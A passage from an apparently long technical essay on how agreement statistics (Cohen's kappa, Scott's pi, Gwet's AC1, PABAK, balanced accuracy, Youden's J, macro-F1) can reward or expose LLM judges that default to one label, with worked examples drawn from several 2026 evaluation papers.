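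Under those assumptions, the judge finds only about a quarter of the responses that meet criterion B. The table shows what happens if it stops trying:

| Judge's behaviour | Pooled raw agreement | Pooled kappa | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on A, poor on B | 94.6% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Good on A, always "unmet" on B | 95.9% | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Always "met" on A, always "unmet" on B | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0 |

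Defaulting to "unmet" on criterion B improves both pooled figures. In the last row the judge doesn't need to read any responses, yet its pooled kappa is 0.75, which many researchers would accept. Using "met" more on A than on B raises the pooled kappa, and anyone who knew the two prevalences could do that. So correcting for chance doesn't help if the researcher pools first, but the average of the separate kappas falls as the judge gets worse.

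Averaging raw agreement over the systems under test can also hide low agreement on some of them. Thakur and colleagues found that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give a model a quiz score more than 10 points away from the human score. On a single set of answers, the score can't be off by more than the share of answers on which judge and human disagree, so the 90% is presumably an average over several models, with agreement below 90% on some of them.

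### Agreement between judges

When there are no reference labels, researchers sometimes check whether several judges agree with one another. Suppose two judges label responses without reading them, each independently choosing "safe" at random 95% of the time. On average, they both answer "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of responses and both answer "unsafe" on another 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Nine such judges would be unanimous on about 63% of responses.

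In a milder case, from the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 68% of comparisons, but with people on only 54% and 53%. The published figures imply that the two judges both recorded a tie in about 21% of comparisons, while Claude and the human voter both did in about 13%. Shared ties therefore account for roughly half of the extra agreement between the two judges, and many of those ties were probably verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

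Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges adds to a single one. Nine LLMs from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The majority choice of 100 people served as the reference label. Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors correlated and put the average, 0.391, into a formula from survey sampling:

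effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The effective number of independent judges would be 9 if the nine judges' errors were unrelated and 1 if they all made the same errors. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine real judges chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges, the figure would be about 0.02%.

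A shared default alone can cause a loss this large. If nine of the random judges that label 95% of responses safe evaluate a set in which 90% are safe, nearly all of them miss the same unsafe responses. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.61, and the panel is worth about 1.5 independent votes.

Kohli's judges seem to have had a different problem, which is that they mostly misread the same sentences. If they had shared only a preference for one label, their errors would be unrelated among items with the same reference label. But the panel was equivalent to only 1.85 independent votes on the contradictions, 1.90 on the entailments and 2.40 on the neutral items. The simulation also kept each judge's label preferences and still came out 22 points above the real panel.

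The nine judges show some signs of a shared lean towards "contradiction", but it is clear only on items whose correct label was "neutral". Among the 51 items that all nine got wrong, the panel mistook neutral items for "contradiction" 14 times and for "entailment" at most seven times. Its errors on entailment items split almost evenly, with 12 for "contradiction" and 11 for "neutral". Weaker evidence comes from the overall count, because any item that isn't a contradiction can be mistaken for one. The panel answered "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 items, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions.

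Kohli also describes the judges as collapsing onto a single class when people disagree. Kohli means that the judges mostly choose the same label for a given item. That label can change from item to item, so this is not over-centralisation. The same nine models did share a default when they compared pairs of responses. All of them leaned towards "A", even though Kohli randomised the order and the prompt warned against position bias. The lean can't have been very strong, since the panel chose the better response 92.7% of the time.

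When judges share a default, a majority vote can make it worse. Suppose nine judges each match the typical programming-feedback judge, with recalls of 96% on valid comments and 25% on invalid ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. The panel rejects an invalid comment only if at least five judges reject it, so recall on invalid comments drops from 25% for a single judge to about 5%. Raw agreement still rises from 91% to 93%, because the panel almost never rejects a valid comment. The real panel of 14 feedback judges did better, rejecting 19.2% of the invalid comments, probably because its members tended to reject the same ones.

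## Chance-corrected coefficients: which ones expose a default label and which reward it

A chance-corrected coefficient discounts the agreement that two raters would reach without distinguishing between the items. Most of these coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The coefficients differ only in how they estimate chance agreement, but a judge that labels everything "safe" can still score 0 on one and 0.89 on another.

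### The formulas

For two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", let *p* be the prevalence of "safe", *q* the share of items the judge labels "safe", and *m* the average of *p* and *q*.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement, two labels | Chance agreement, *k* labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | sum of *p* × *q* over the labels |
| Scott's pi | *m*² + (1 − *m*)² | sum of *m*² over the labels |
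| PABAK | 1/2 | 1/*k* |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*m*(1 − *m*) | sum of *m*(1 − *m*) over the labels, divided by *k* − 1 |

Kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, while pi, from 1955, uses the average of the two raters' rates. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that kappa allows the raters to differ in how often they use a label, while pi assumes that they don't.

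PABAK stands for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa". It ignores the label rates and assumes that guessing raters would use all the labels equally often. With two labels, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. It is also called the G-index or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

AC1 comes from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008). With two labels, its chance agreement is exactly one minus that of Scott's pi, so as the labels become more lopsided, pi subtracts more agreement as chance and AC1 subtracts less.

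Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers often use for panels of judges, is nearly the same as pi. For two raters who label *n* items, Rao and Callison-Burch give a formula that reduces to

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / 2*n*.

With 100 items, the difference is at most about 0.01 unless pi is negative.

The phi coefficient has a different form. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels, coded as 0 and 1. If *c* is the share of items that both raters label "safe", then

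phi = (*c* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that with two labels, phi is identical to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, and one version of Kendall's tau. Reporting more than one of these therefore adds no information.

For Judge C in the earlier example, *p* is 0.90 and *q* is 0.80. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74. Raw agreement is 0.86, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.26 = 0.46. The other values follow in the same way:

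| | Judge A (always "safe") | Judge B (finds 1 of 10 unsafe) | Judge C (finds 8 of 10 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Scott's pi | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Phi | undefined | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Kappa, pi and phi rank Judge C well above Judge B, but PABAK and AC1 rank Judge C last, as raw agreement does. To three decimals, AC1 scores the constant judge slightly higher than Judge B (0.890 versus 0.887).

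### Why a constant judge has a kappa of zero

A constant judge's raw agreement equals the prevalence *p* of its default label. Its chance agreement is also *p*, because the judge assigns the default label with probability 1 and every other label with probability 0. The numerator of kappa is therefore *p* − *p* = 0, and the denominator is 1 − *p*. Kappa is 0 if the reference labels include at least one other label, and undefined (0/0) if they don't.

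A judge that always gives the same label has a kappa of 0 for any number of labels and any prevalence, which is kappa's main advantage here. For example, a judge that always answers "safe" scores 0 whether 50% or 99% of the responses are safe.

Pi is negative for a judge that always gives the same label. With two labels it equals −(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which is −0.05 when the prevalence *p* of that label is 90% and −0.33 when it is 50%. Phi is undefined because constant labels have no variance, so a program may return an error or a blank for the judge that most needs attention.

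A kappa of zero alone doesn't show that a judge defaults to one label. A judge that flags ten responses at random also has a kappa of about 0, because its raw agreement equals chance agreement on average. How often the judge assigns each label distinguishes the two cases.

Kappa also treats the two raters symmetrically, so if the reference labels never vary, it is 0 for every judge that varies its labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this problem in RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. The standard way of loading the data for LLM judges always puts the better response first, so the reference label is always "A". When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the kappas of their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

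Kappa, pi, phi, PABAK and AC1 stay the same if misses and false alarms are swapped, as Rao and Callison-Burch note for several such measures, so they don't show which label a judge favours. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are unsafe, and a judge flags ten and is right about eight. It misses 12 unsafe responses and Judge C misses two, but both have a kappa of 0.46.

### The prevalence paradox

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes of kappa. The better known, the prevalence paradox, is that raters can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa if one label dominates.

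The table shows the effect for two judges. One correctly labels 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe ones, and the other always answers "safe".

| Share of responses that are unsafe | Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Good | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Constant | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | Good | 95% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10% | Constant | 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
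| 1% | Good | 95% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1% | Constant | 99% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The good judge is equally good in all three sets, yet its kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.26. A researcher who saw only the last figure might reject the judge. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between test sets with different label prevalence.

Part of the fall is justified, though, because the same judge's flags are much less reliable when unsafe responses are rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses are unsafe, the good judge finds 95 of the 100 unsafe responses but also flags 495 safe ones, so only 16% of its flags are right.

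In a starker example from Gwet, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. They agree that 118 have it but disagree on the other seven, with one rater saying no for five and the other saying no for two. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.029. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition because the raters seem highly reliable.

But the two raters together marked seven people as lacking the trait, and they didn't agree on any of them. As with the rare violations in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, we can't tell from the data whether they are good raters who made a few mistakes. The high raw agreement doesn't settle this, because two raters who labelled at random at these rates would also agree about 94.5% of the time.

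### One rating in six hundred

A low kappa can rest on very little evidence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models that accept both images and text describe politically sensitive subjects. Three human experts labelled 200 responses, and one of their questions was whether the response was in the same language as the prompt. On that question, raw agreement was 99.0% and AC1 was 0.99, but the average kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.17 (0.16 in one table).

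The experts answered "yes" in 99.3% of the 600 ratings. These percentages imply that they answered "no" four times, on three responses. Two experts said "no" on one of these responses, and one expert said "no" on each of the other two.

The paper's Fleiss' kappa, the multi-rater version of pi, was 0.24. It would have been about 0.60 if the third expert had also said "no" to the response that the other two rejected. A coefficient that changes this much with one rating in 600 can't support a conclusion about the panel.

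This is a strong argument against relying on kappa here. Telling Chinese from English is easy, so it is far more likely that the experts made one or two slips than that they couldn't do the task. But AC1 does not solve the problem of having so few responses in the wrong language. An expert who answered "yes" to everything without reading would also have had a very high AC1 with the others. To show that the panel can recognise a response in the wrong language, the researchers would need more such responses.

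### How AC1 comes to favour a default

Gwet's argument for AC1 starts by assuming that a rater either knows an item's true label or guesses, picking one of the two labels with equal probability. An agreement counts as chance if at least one rater guessed. The raters agree half the time in such cases, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one of them guessed.

That probability can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 1 when the raters split the items evenly between the labels and 0 when both give every item the same label. Gwet reasons that if a trait is very rare or very common, competent raters will produce lopsided labels, so an even split suggests guessing. Halving 4*m*(1 − *m*) gives the 2*m*(1 − *m*) in the formula.

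An over-centralised judge doesn't fit this model, because it doesn't guess evenly. When it can't tell whether a response is safe, it answers "safe", and the formula treats the skewed labels as evidence of knowledge. For Judge A, *m* is 0.95, so the formula estimates that someone guessed on only 19% of the responses, although Judge A ignored the content of all 100.

Gwet's analysis of the paradox also assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both labels. Gwet acknowledges that without this assumption, even raw agreement depends on prevalence. A constant judge violates the assumption maximally, because it is always right on one label and always wrong on the other.

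AC1 can also discount only a limited amount of agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement never exceeds 0.5. With two labels, AC1 is therefore never lower than PABAK. Any judge with 90% raw agreement has an AC1 of at least 0.80, however little its labels depend on the items.

PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it ranks judges on the same items exactly as raw agreement does and can't expose a default label that raw agreement hides.

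Interpreting AC1 with the verbal scales that researchers use for kappa makes the problem worse. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, Judge A's AC1 of 0.89 would count as "almost perfect" agreement, the label for values from 0.81 to 1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa scales to AC1 because the two coefficients' values aren't comparable.

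In the programming-feedback study, the typical judge, with recalls of 96% and 25%, would have a kappa of 0.24 and an AC1 of 0.89. A judge that called every comment valid would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.92, so anyone choosing between the two by AC1 would pick the constant judge.

### When AC1 or PABAK is a sound choice

Despite these problems, several papers from 2026 prefer AC1 or PABAK to kappa. The most careful is *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLMs help professionals breach their own codes of ethics. An LLM judge reads a clause from a code, a request and a response. It decides whether the response carries out the request, whether it conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. Each request that conflicts with a clause has a harmless twin.

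Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 before they had any human labels, and they print kappa and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient beside it:

| Judge's decision | Requests | AC1 | Kappa | Brennan–Prediger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the request? | conflicting | 0.894 | 0.726 | 0.874 |
| Conflicts with the clause? | conflicting | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Refuses or warns? | conflicting | 0.926 | 0.880 | 0.918 |
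| Carries out the request? | harmless | 0.980 | 0.545 | 0.974 |
| Conflicts with the clause? | harmless | 0.916 | 0.663 | 0.897 |
| Refuses or warns? | harmless | 0.977 | 0.695 | 0.970 |

All three coefficients are fairly high on the conflicting requests, so the choice between them matters little there. On the harmless requests, kappa drops most where AC1 is highest, so a reader who saw only AC1 would think the judge did best on the decision with the least evidence that it can recognise the rare label.

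The strongest evidence against a default comes from a separate experiment. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 responses that the judge had found in breach of a clause and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" in 91% of cases. A judge that answered "violated" by default would have kept its verdict. The experiment shows that the judge's verdicts depend on the clause, but it doesn't rule out a default to "not violated", because it included only responses the judge had found in breach.

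AC1 is a reasonable summary in such a case because other evidence shows that the judge responds to the items. It is also reasonable for trained people doing an easy task, like Yang and colleagues' experts. In both cases, the researcher has reason to believe that one label dominates because most items belong in that category, and wants to know how often the raters will agree on a similar mix of items. PABAK is acceptable wherever raw agreement is, since it contains the same information.

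PABAK and AC1 are unsuitable for finding out whether a judge has a default, because a high value already assumes part of the answer. Data that look reassuring under AC1 can be worrying on closer inspection. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether instructions to ignore citations make LLM judges call too many ties. It reported PABAK and AC1 for its human annotators because kappa falls sharply when the labels are skewed. Two annotators judged whether the responses in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. Raw agreement was 92%, PABAK 0.84 and AC1 0.918.

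Both annotators called 183 of the pairs equivalent. At least one annotator called the other 17 different, but both did so for only one of them. Their overall agreement was still 92% (184 pairs). The annotators may be right that most pairs were equivalent, but the data offer almost no evidence that they could spot the exceptions. Reporting kappa, which would have been low, would have made this problem visible to readers.

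Zhao and colleagues' main result depends on other items, where kappa would have caused no trouble. The annotators agreed on all 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality, and they gave 91 of those pairs the same preference label. Skewed labels lower kappa only if the raters disagree, and since these labels weren't all the same, kappa would be exactly 1.

Kappa is exactly zero when one of two raters gives every item the same label. This may explain a result from one check of TenetBench, in which annotators rated whether the requests were plausible and one label made up 98.2% of the ratings. Kappa fell to 0.000, although even the pair of annotators who agreed least had a raw agreement of 94.9%. Anichkov and colleagues present this as a failure of the coefficient, and they cite another benchmark with a kappa of 0.000 at 93.8% agreement. But if one annotator did use the same label throughout,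 kappa gave the right result, because a constant rater provides no evidence of being able to tell plausible requests from implausible ones.

When the rare label is the one that matters, a judge can miss most of the important cases. Yang and colleagues asked LLM judges whether each of 200 responses promoted the Chinese government's official narrative. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 23 responses that did and wrongly flagged three others, for a recall of 0.44. These figures imply that the experts' majority identified 41 such responses, of which Claude found 18.

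| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Constant judge ("does not promote it") | 79.5% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Claude's AC1 is only 0.07 higher than that of a judge that never finds anything, but its kappa is 0.51 higher. Readers would not have learned of the low recall from AC1, but Yang and colleagues disclosed it and treated their rates as lower bounds.

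Kappa or phi, reported with the number of items for each reference label, is therefore the safer choice for a judge that might have a default label. If a label has very few items, neither a low kappa nor a high AC1 is strong evidence about the judge.

### Does kappa penalise the wrong label rate?

An over-centralised judge uses its default label too often, so it would be convenient if kappa fell whenever a judge's label rates differed from prevalence. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that it does. With two labels, they show that

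kappa / phi = 2√(*xy*) / (*x* + *y*), where *x* = *p*(1 − *q*) and *y* = *q*(1 − *p*).

The ratio compares the geometric mean of *x* and *y* with their ordinary average. The geometric mean is never larger, and the two are equal only if *x* = *y*, which requires *p* = *q*. Kappa is therefore never larger than phi in size, and is smaller whenever the judge uses a label more or less often than the reference does. In one of their examples, ten of 100 items are positive and the judge finds five of them with no false alarms, which gives a kappa of 0.643 and a phi of 0.688.

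The proof is correct, but it compares kappa with phi for the same judge. It doesn't show that a judge with a larger mismatch has a lower kappa than another judge. At fixed raw agreement, the opposite can happen:

| | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
| Reference "yes", judge "yes" | 45 | 25 |
| Reference "yes", judge "no" | 15 | 35 |
| Reference "no", judge "yes" | 25 | 5 |
| Reference "no", judge "no" | 15 | 35 |
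| Judge label rate of "yes" (prevalence 60%) | 70% | 30% |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Phi | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Judge D answers "yes" 10 points too often and Judge E 30 points too rarely, yet Judge E has twice the kappa. This is the second paradox in Feinstein and Cicchetti's paper. When one rater leans towards "yes" and the other towards "no", they would agree less often by chance, so kappa subtracts less from their raw agreement.

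The paradox looks less strange when we compare how often each judge's "yes" is right. A "yes" from Judge E is right 25 times out of 30 (83%), compared with 64% for Judge D and 60% for a judge that labels at random. Judge E's labels carry more information, and phi is also higher for Judge E.

A mismatch between prevalence and the judge's label rate limits how high kappa can go. With a prevalence of 60% and a judge label rate of 30%, raw agreement can't exceed 70%, which caps kappa at 0.44 and phi at 0.53. Neither judge is close to these limits, so the caps don't affect how the two judges rank.

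The choice between kappa and phi can still change which of two closely scored judges ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid programming comments, would have a kappa of 0.22, below the typical feedback judge's 0.24. By phi, Gemini is ahead, at 0.25 to 0.24. Gemini called about 81% of the comments valid when the true share was 92%, and kappa's penalty for that mismatch is just large enough to reverse the order.

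Kappa can therefore expose a constant judge and still score a judge with a strong default above one that catches twice as many errors, as Gemini does here. This ranking has some basis, since only about 21% of Gemini's rejections would be right, compared with 34% for the judge with the strong default. Someone who mainly wants to catch bad comments would disagree with the ranking, and balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which weight recall on both classes equally, rank Gemini clearly higher.

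### Ordered labels and ties

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, even on an ordered scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch recommend it for ordered scales. It applies this credit to both raw agreement and chance agreement, then uses the same formula as ordinary kappa.

A constant judge still scores 0. Its labels never vary, so pairing them with the reference labels at random gives the same average credit as the real pairing. This solves the problem with "within one point" agreement described earlier.

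However, weighted kappa can be high enough for a judge to pass as excellent even if it never uses the top or bottom score. Suppose the scores on a five-point scale are equally common, and a judge turns every 1 into a 2 and every 5 into a 4 but is otherwise right. Its ordinary kappa is 0.50. Its weighted kappa is 0.71 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between scores, and 0.86 if it grows with the square of the distance.

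Pairwise comparisons with ties can also use partial credit, because "tie" lies between "A is better" and "B is better". *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared six LLM judges with five people on 120 pairs of answers. It scored a match as 1, a tie against a clear preference as 0.5, and opposite preferences as 0.

People called a tie in 23% of their judgements. A judge that always tied would earn 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.615 on average. A judge that never tied and picked the person's favourite in 70% of the other comparisons would earn about 0.65. The difference is small, although the first judge provides no information. Corrected for chance, the first judge scores 0 and the second about 0.31, assuming the judge and the people each choose A and B equally often. Casu and colleagues justify the correction by saying that a judge could otherwise gain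 by tying more often than people do.

The concern was realistic, because five of the six judges produced ties more often than the people did, and the highest rate was 42%. Casu and colleagues derived each preference from two separate scores from 1 to 10, so a judge that crowds its scores into one part of the scale also produces more ties.

The judges' weighted kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, and each of the five people scored only 0.30 to 0.41 against the other four. When a judge and a person both picked a winner, they chose the same one 69% to 75% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about when to call a tie, and the people often disagreed about that too.

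### Twenty-one judges and a misleading gap

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far of raw agreement and kappa for LLM judges. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges from nine providers on RewardBench, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, which human experts labelled "A", "B" or "tie". JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

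On MT-Bench, every judge's exact-match rate with the experts was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. The average gap was 38.6 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and describe it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa follows directly from the definition of kappa. Write *a* for raw agreement and *e* for chance agreement. Then

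gap = *a* − (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *e*).

The gap alone can't reveal a default label, because it grows with both chance agreement and the share of items on which the judge and the reference disagree. A perfect judge has no gap, even if 99% of the items carry one label. With two equally common reference labels, *e* is 0.5 and the gap is 1 − *a*, the judge's error rate. A judge that labels 60% of such items correctly and has no preference for either label has a gap of 40 points, the same as Judge C.

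Norman and colleagues' results confirm this. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was only 1.3 points away, yet its gap on MT-Bench was 41.2 points. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19.2 points away, the most of any judge, and its gap was slightly smaller, at 40.4 points.

Norman and colleagues' explanation for the large gap on MT-Bench is also wrong. They put chance agreement at about one third and say that the balance of the three labels raises it, but balance lowers it. If two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squared rates, which is smallest when all the labels are equally common.

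The published numbers are inconsistent with a chance agreement of one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With three balanced labels, an exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77 and a gap of less than 8 points. Rearranging the formula shows what chance agreement would have to be:

*e* = gap / (1 − kappa) = 0.338 / 0.489 = 0.69.

For two raters with the same label rates, a value this high would require more than 80% of the items to carry one label.

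A more likely cause is that the two figures describe different sets of items. When computing exact match, Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie. They don't say that they do the same for kappa. If they had left ties out there too, only "A" and "B" would remain as reference labels, and kappa would be about 0.70 if those two were equally common.

The ties could account for the figures. Suppose the experts called 15% of the comparisons a tie, and the judge never called a tie but matched the experts on 84.9% of the rest. Suppose also that the experts and the judge each chose "A" as often as "B".

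| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact match without the experts' ties | 0.849 |
| Raw agreement on all comparisons | 0.722 |
| Kappa on all comparisons | 0.516 |

The result is very close to the published kappa of 0.511. In this example, about 13 of the 33 points come from leaving out ties and about 21 from the correction for chance (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The true share of ties may be different, but a large part of the reported gap probably doesn't come from the correction for chance.

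Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa or alpha alongside exact match is still good. However, the coefficients need to be computed on a consistent set of items, and judges need to be compared on the same test set. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

Correcting for chance also can't expose a default label if the coefficient compares the judge only with itself. Norman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent judges were when they repeated their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, 0.992, because it gave nearly the same verdicts each time, repeating its strong preference for one position. Its kappa with the reference labels on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

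## Reweighting agreement so that a default label is penalised

Chance-corrected coefficients start from raw agreement and subtract the agreement a judge could reach without reading the items. Another remedy is to reweight the items so that each label has the same total weight. Raw agreement favours a judge that defaults to the most common label because most items have that label, and equal weighting removes this advantage.

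### From raw agreement to balanced accuracy

Inverse-probability weighting counts each item in inverse proportion to the prevalence of its reference label. In the example with 90 safe and 10 unsafe responses, each safe response gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and each unsafe response a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The 90 safe responses then weigh 100 in total, and so do the 10 unsafe ones. Judge C labels 78 safe and 8 unsafe responses correctly, so its weighted agreement is

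(78 × 1.11 + 8 × 10) / 200 = 0.83.

The general case works the same way. Suppose a test set has *n* items and *k* labels, where *nᵢ* items carry label *i* and the judge's recall of that label is *rᵢ*.

- Each item with label *i* has weight *n*/*nᵢ*, so all the items with that label weigh *n* together.
- The judge is right about a share *rᵢ* of them and earns *n* × *rᵢ*.
- Over all the labels, the judge earns *n* × (sum of the recalls) out of a possible *n* × *k*.

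Dividing the two gives the sum of the recalls divided by *k*, which is balanced accuracy. It is also the raw agreement we would expect from the judge on a test set with the same kinds of items but an equal number for each label.

A constant judge has a recall of 1 for its default label and 0 for every other label, so its balanced accuracy is 1/*k*. A judge that assigns labels at random gets the same score on average. If it gives label *i* to a share *qᵢ* of the items, its recall for that label is about *qᵢ*, and these shares add up to 1. Every judge that ignores the items therefore has the same expected score, regardless of its default label or the prevalence of each label.

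Because 0.50 looks like partial success, it helps to rescale the measure so that such judges get 0 and a perfect judge gets 1:

(balanced accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

With two labels, this is Youden's J, the sum of the two recalls minus one. It dates from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests.

| | Judge A (always "safe") | Judge B (finds 1 of 10 unsafe) | Judge C (finds 8 of 10 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
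| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Balanced accuracy also reverses the ranking of the programming-feedback judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the typical feedback judge, although its raw agreement is about nine points lower.

Unlike kappa, J does not change with prevalence if the judge's recalls stay the same. The good judge's kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.26 as unsafe responses became rarer, but its J stayed at 0.90.

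### Why macro-F1 is less suitable

Macro-F1, the last row of the table, is a common alternative. It combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's uses of a label that are right. The F1 of a label is

2 × (items on which both judge and reference give the label) / (judge's uses + reference uses),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. Judge A's F1 is 180/190 = 0.95 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", which average to 0.47.

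Macro-F1 ranks the three judges correctly, but it has no fixed score for a judge that ignores the items. On this set, a judge that flags ten responses at random gets about 0.50, one that tosses a coin gets about 0.40, and Judge A falls in between. A constant judge's score also depends on the prevalence *p* of its default label. With two labels it is *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.33 on a balanced set and almost 0.50 on a very skewed one. A reader therefore needs to know the prevalence to tell whether a judge with a macro-F1 of 0.50 does better than one that ignores the items.

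F1 for a single label is worse, because it ignores the items that both the judge and the reference give the other label. If half the responses are violations, a judge that flags every response has an F1 of 0.67 on "violation", while a judge that finds half the violations and wrongly flags only 5% of the other responses gets 0.65.

### The case for choosing judges by balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, researchers at Meta argue that developers who want to compare how often different models break a rule should use balanced accuracy to choose an LLM judge. They want a measure that doesn't depend on how common each label is in the validation set or on which label counts as "positive", and that gives both labels equal importance. Raw agreement fails the first and third requirements.

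Their first example comes from a proprietary set of 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) are violations. We call the two candidates Judge F and Judge G.

| | Judge F | Judge G |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 compliant responses | 133 | 69 |
| Precision of "violation" | 32% | 41% |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 of "violation" | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
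| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Only balanced accuracy ranks Judge F higher, and the Meta researchers consider this the correct choice. But that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Judge F finds 16 more violations than Judge G and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Raw agreement weights the two errors equally, so Judge F scores lower. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, because compliant responses are 11 times as common as violations. A safety team might well accept four false alarms to find one more violation, while a team that blocks users automatically might not.

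The 11 comes from the make-up of the test set, not from a judgement about how serious each error is. On a set with 1% violations, a judge could raise up to 99 false alarms to catch one more violation without lowering its balanced accuracy. If the relative seriousness of the errors is known, the weights should reflect it directly. Otherwise, equal weight for each label is a sensible default, and it never gives credit to a judge that returns the same label every time.

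The other example in *Balanced Accuracy* supports its case less well. Of 1,000 responses, 200 are violations. Judge H finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while Judge K finds 40 and raises none. H scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy (0.61 to 0.60), and K scores slightly higher on raw agreement (0.84 to 0.83). *Balanced Accuracy* presents H as the better judge because its J is higher, and J is the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences between models.

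However, random variation in the judge's labels also matters, and K's labels vary less. Suppose two models break the rule in 20% and 25% of their responses, and a judge labels 1,000 responses from each. Judge H should flag 7.0% and 8.1% of the responses, and Judge K 4.0% and 5.0%. The difference is slightly larger with H, but the sampling noise is about a quarter larger. Judge K would put the models in the right order about 86% of the time, compared with 83% for H. So the judge with the highest J is not always the best one for comparing models, especially when the candidate judges have similar J.

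### A simulation of 100,000 choices

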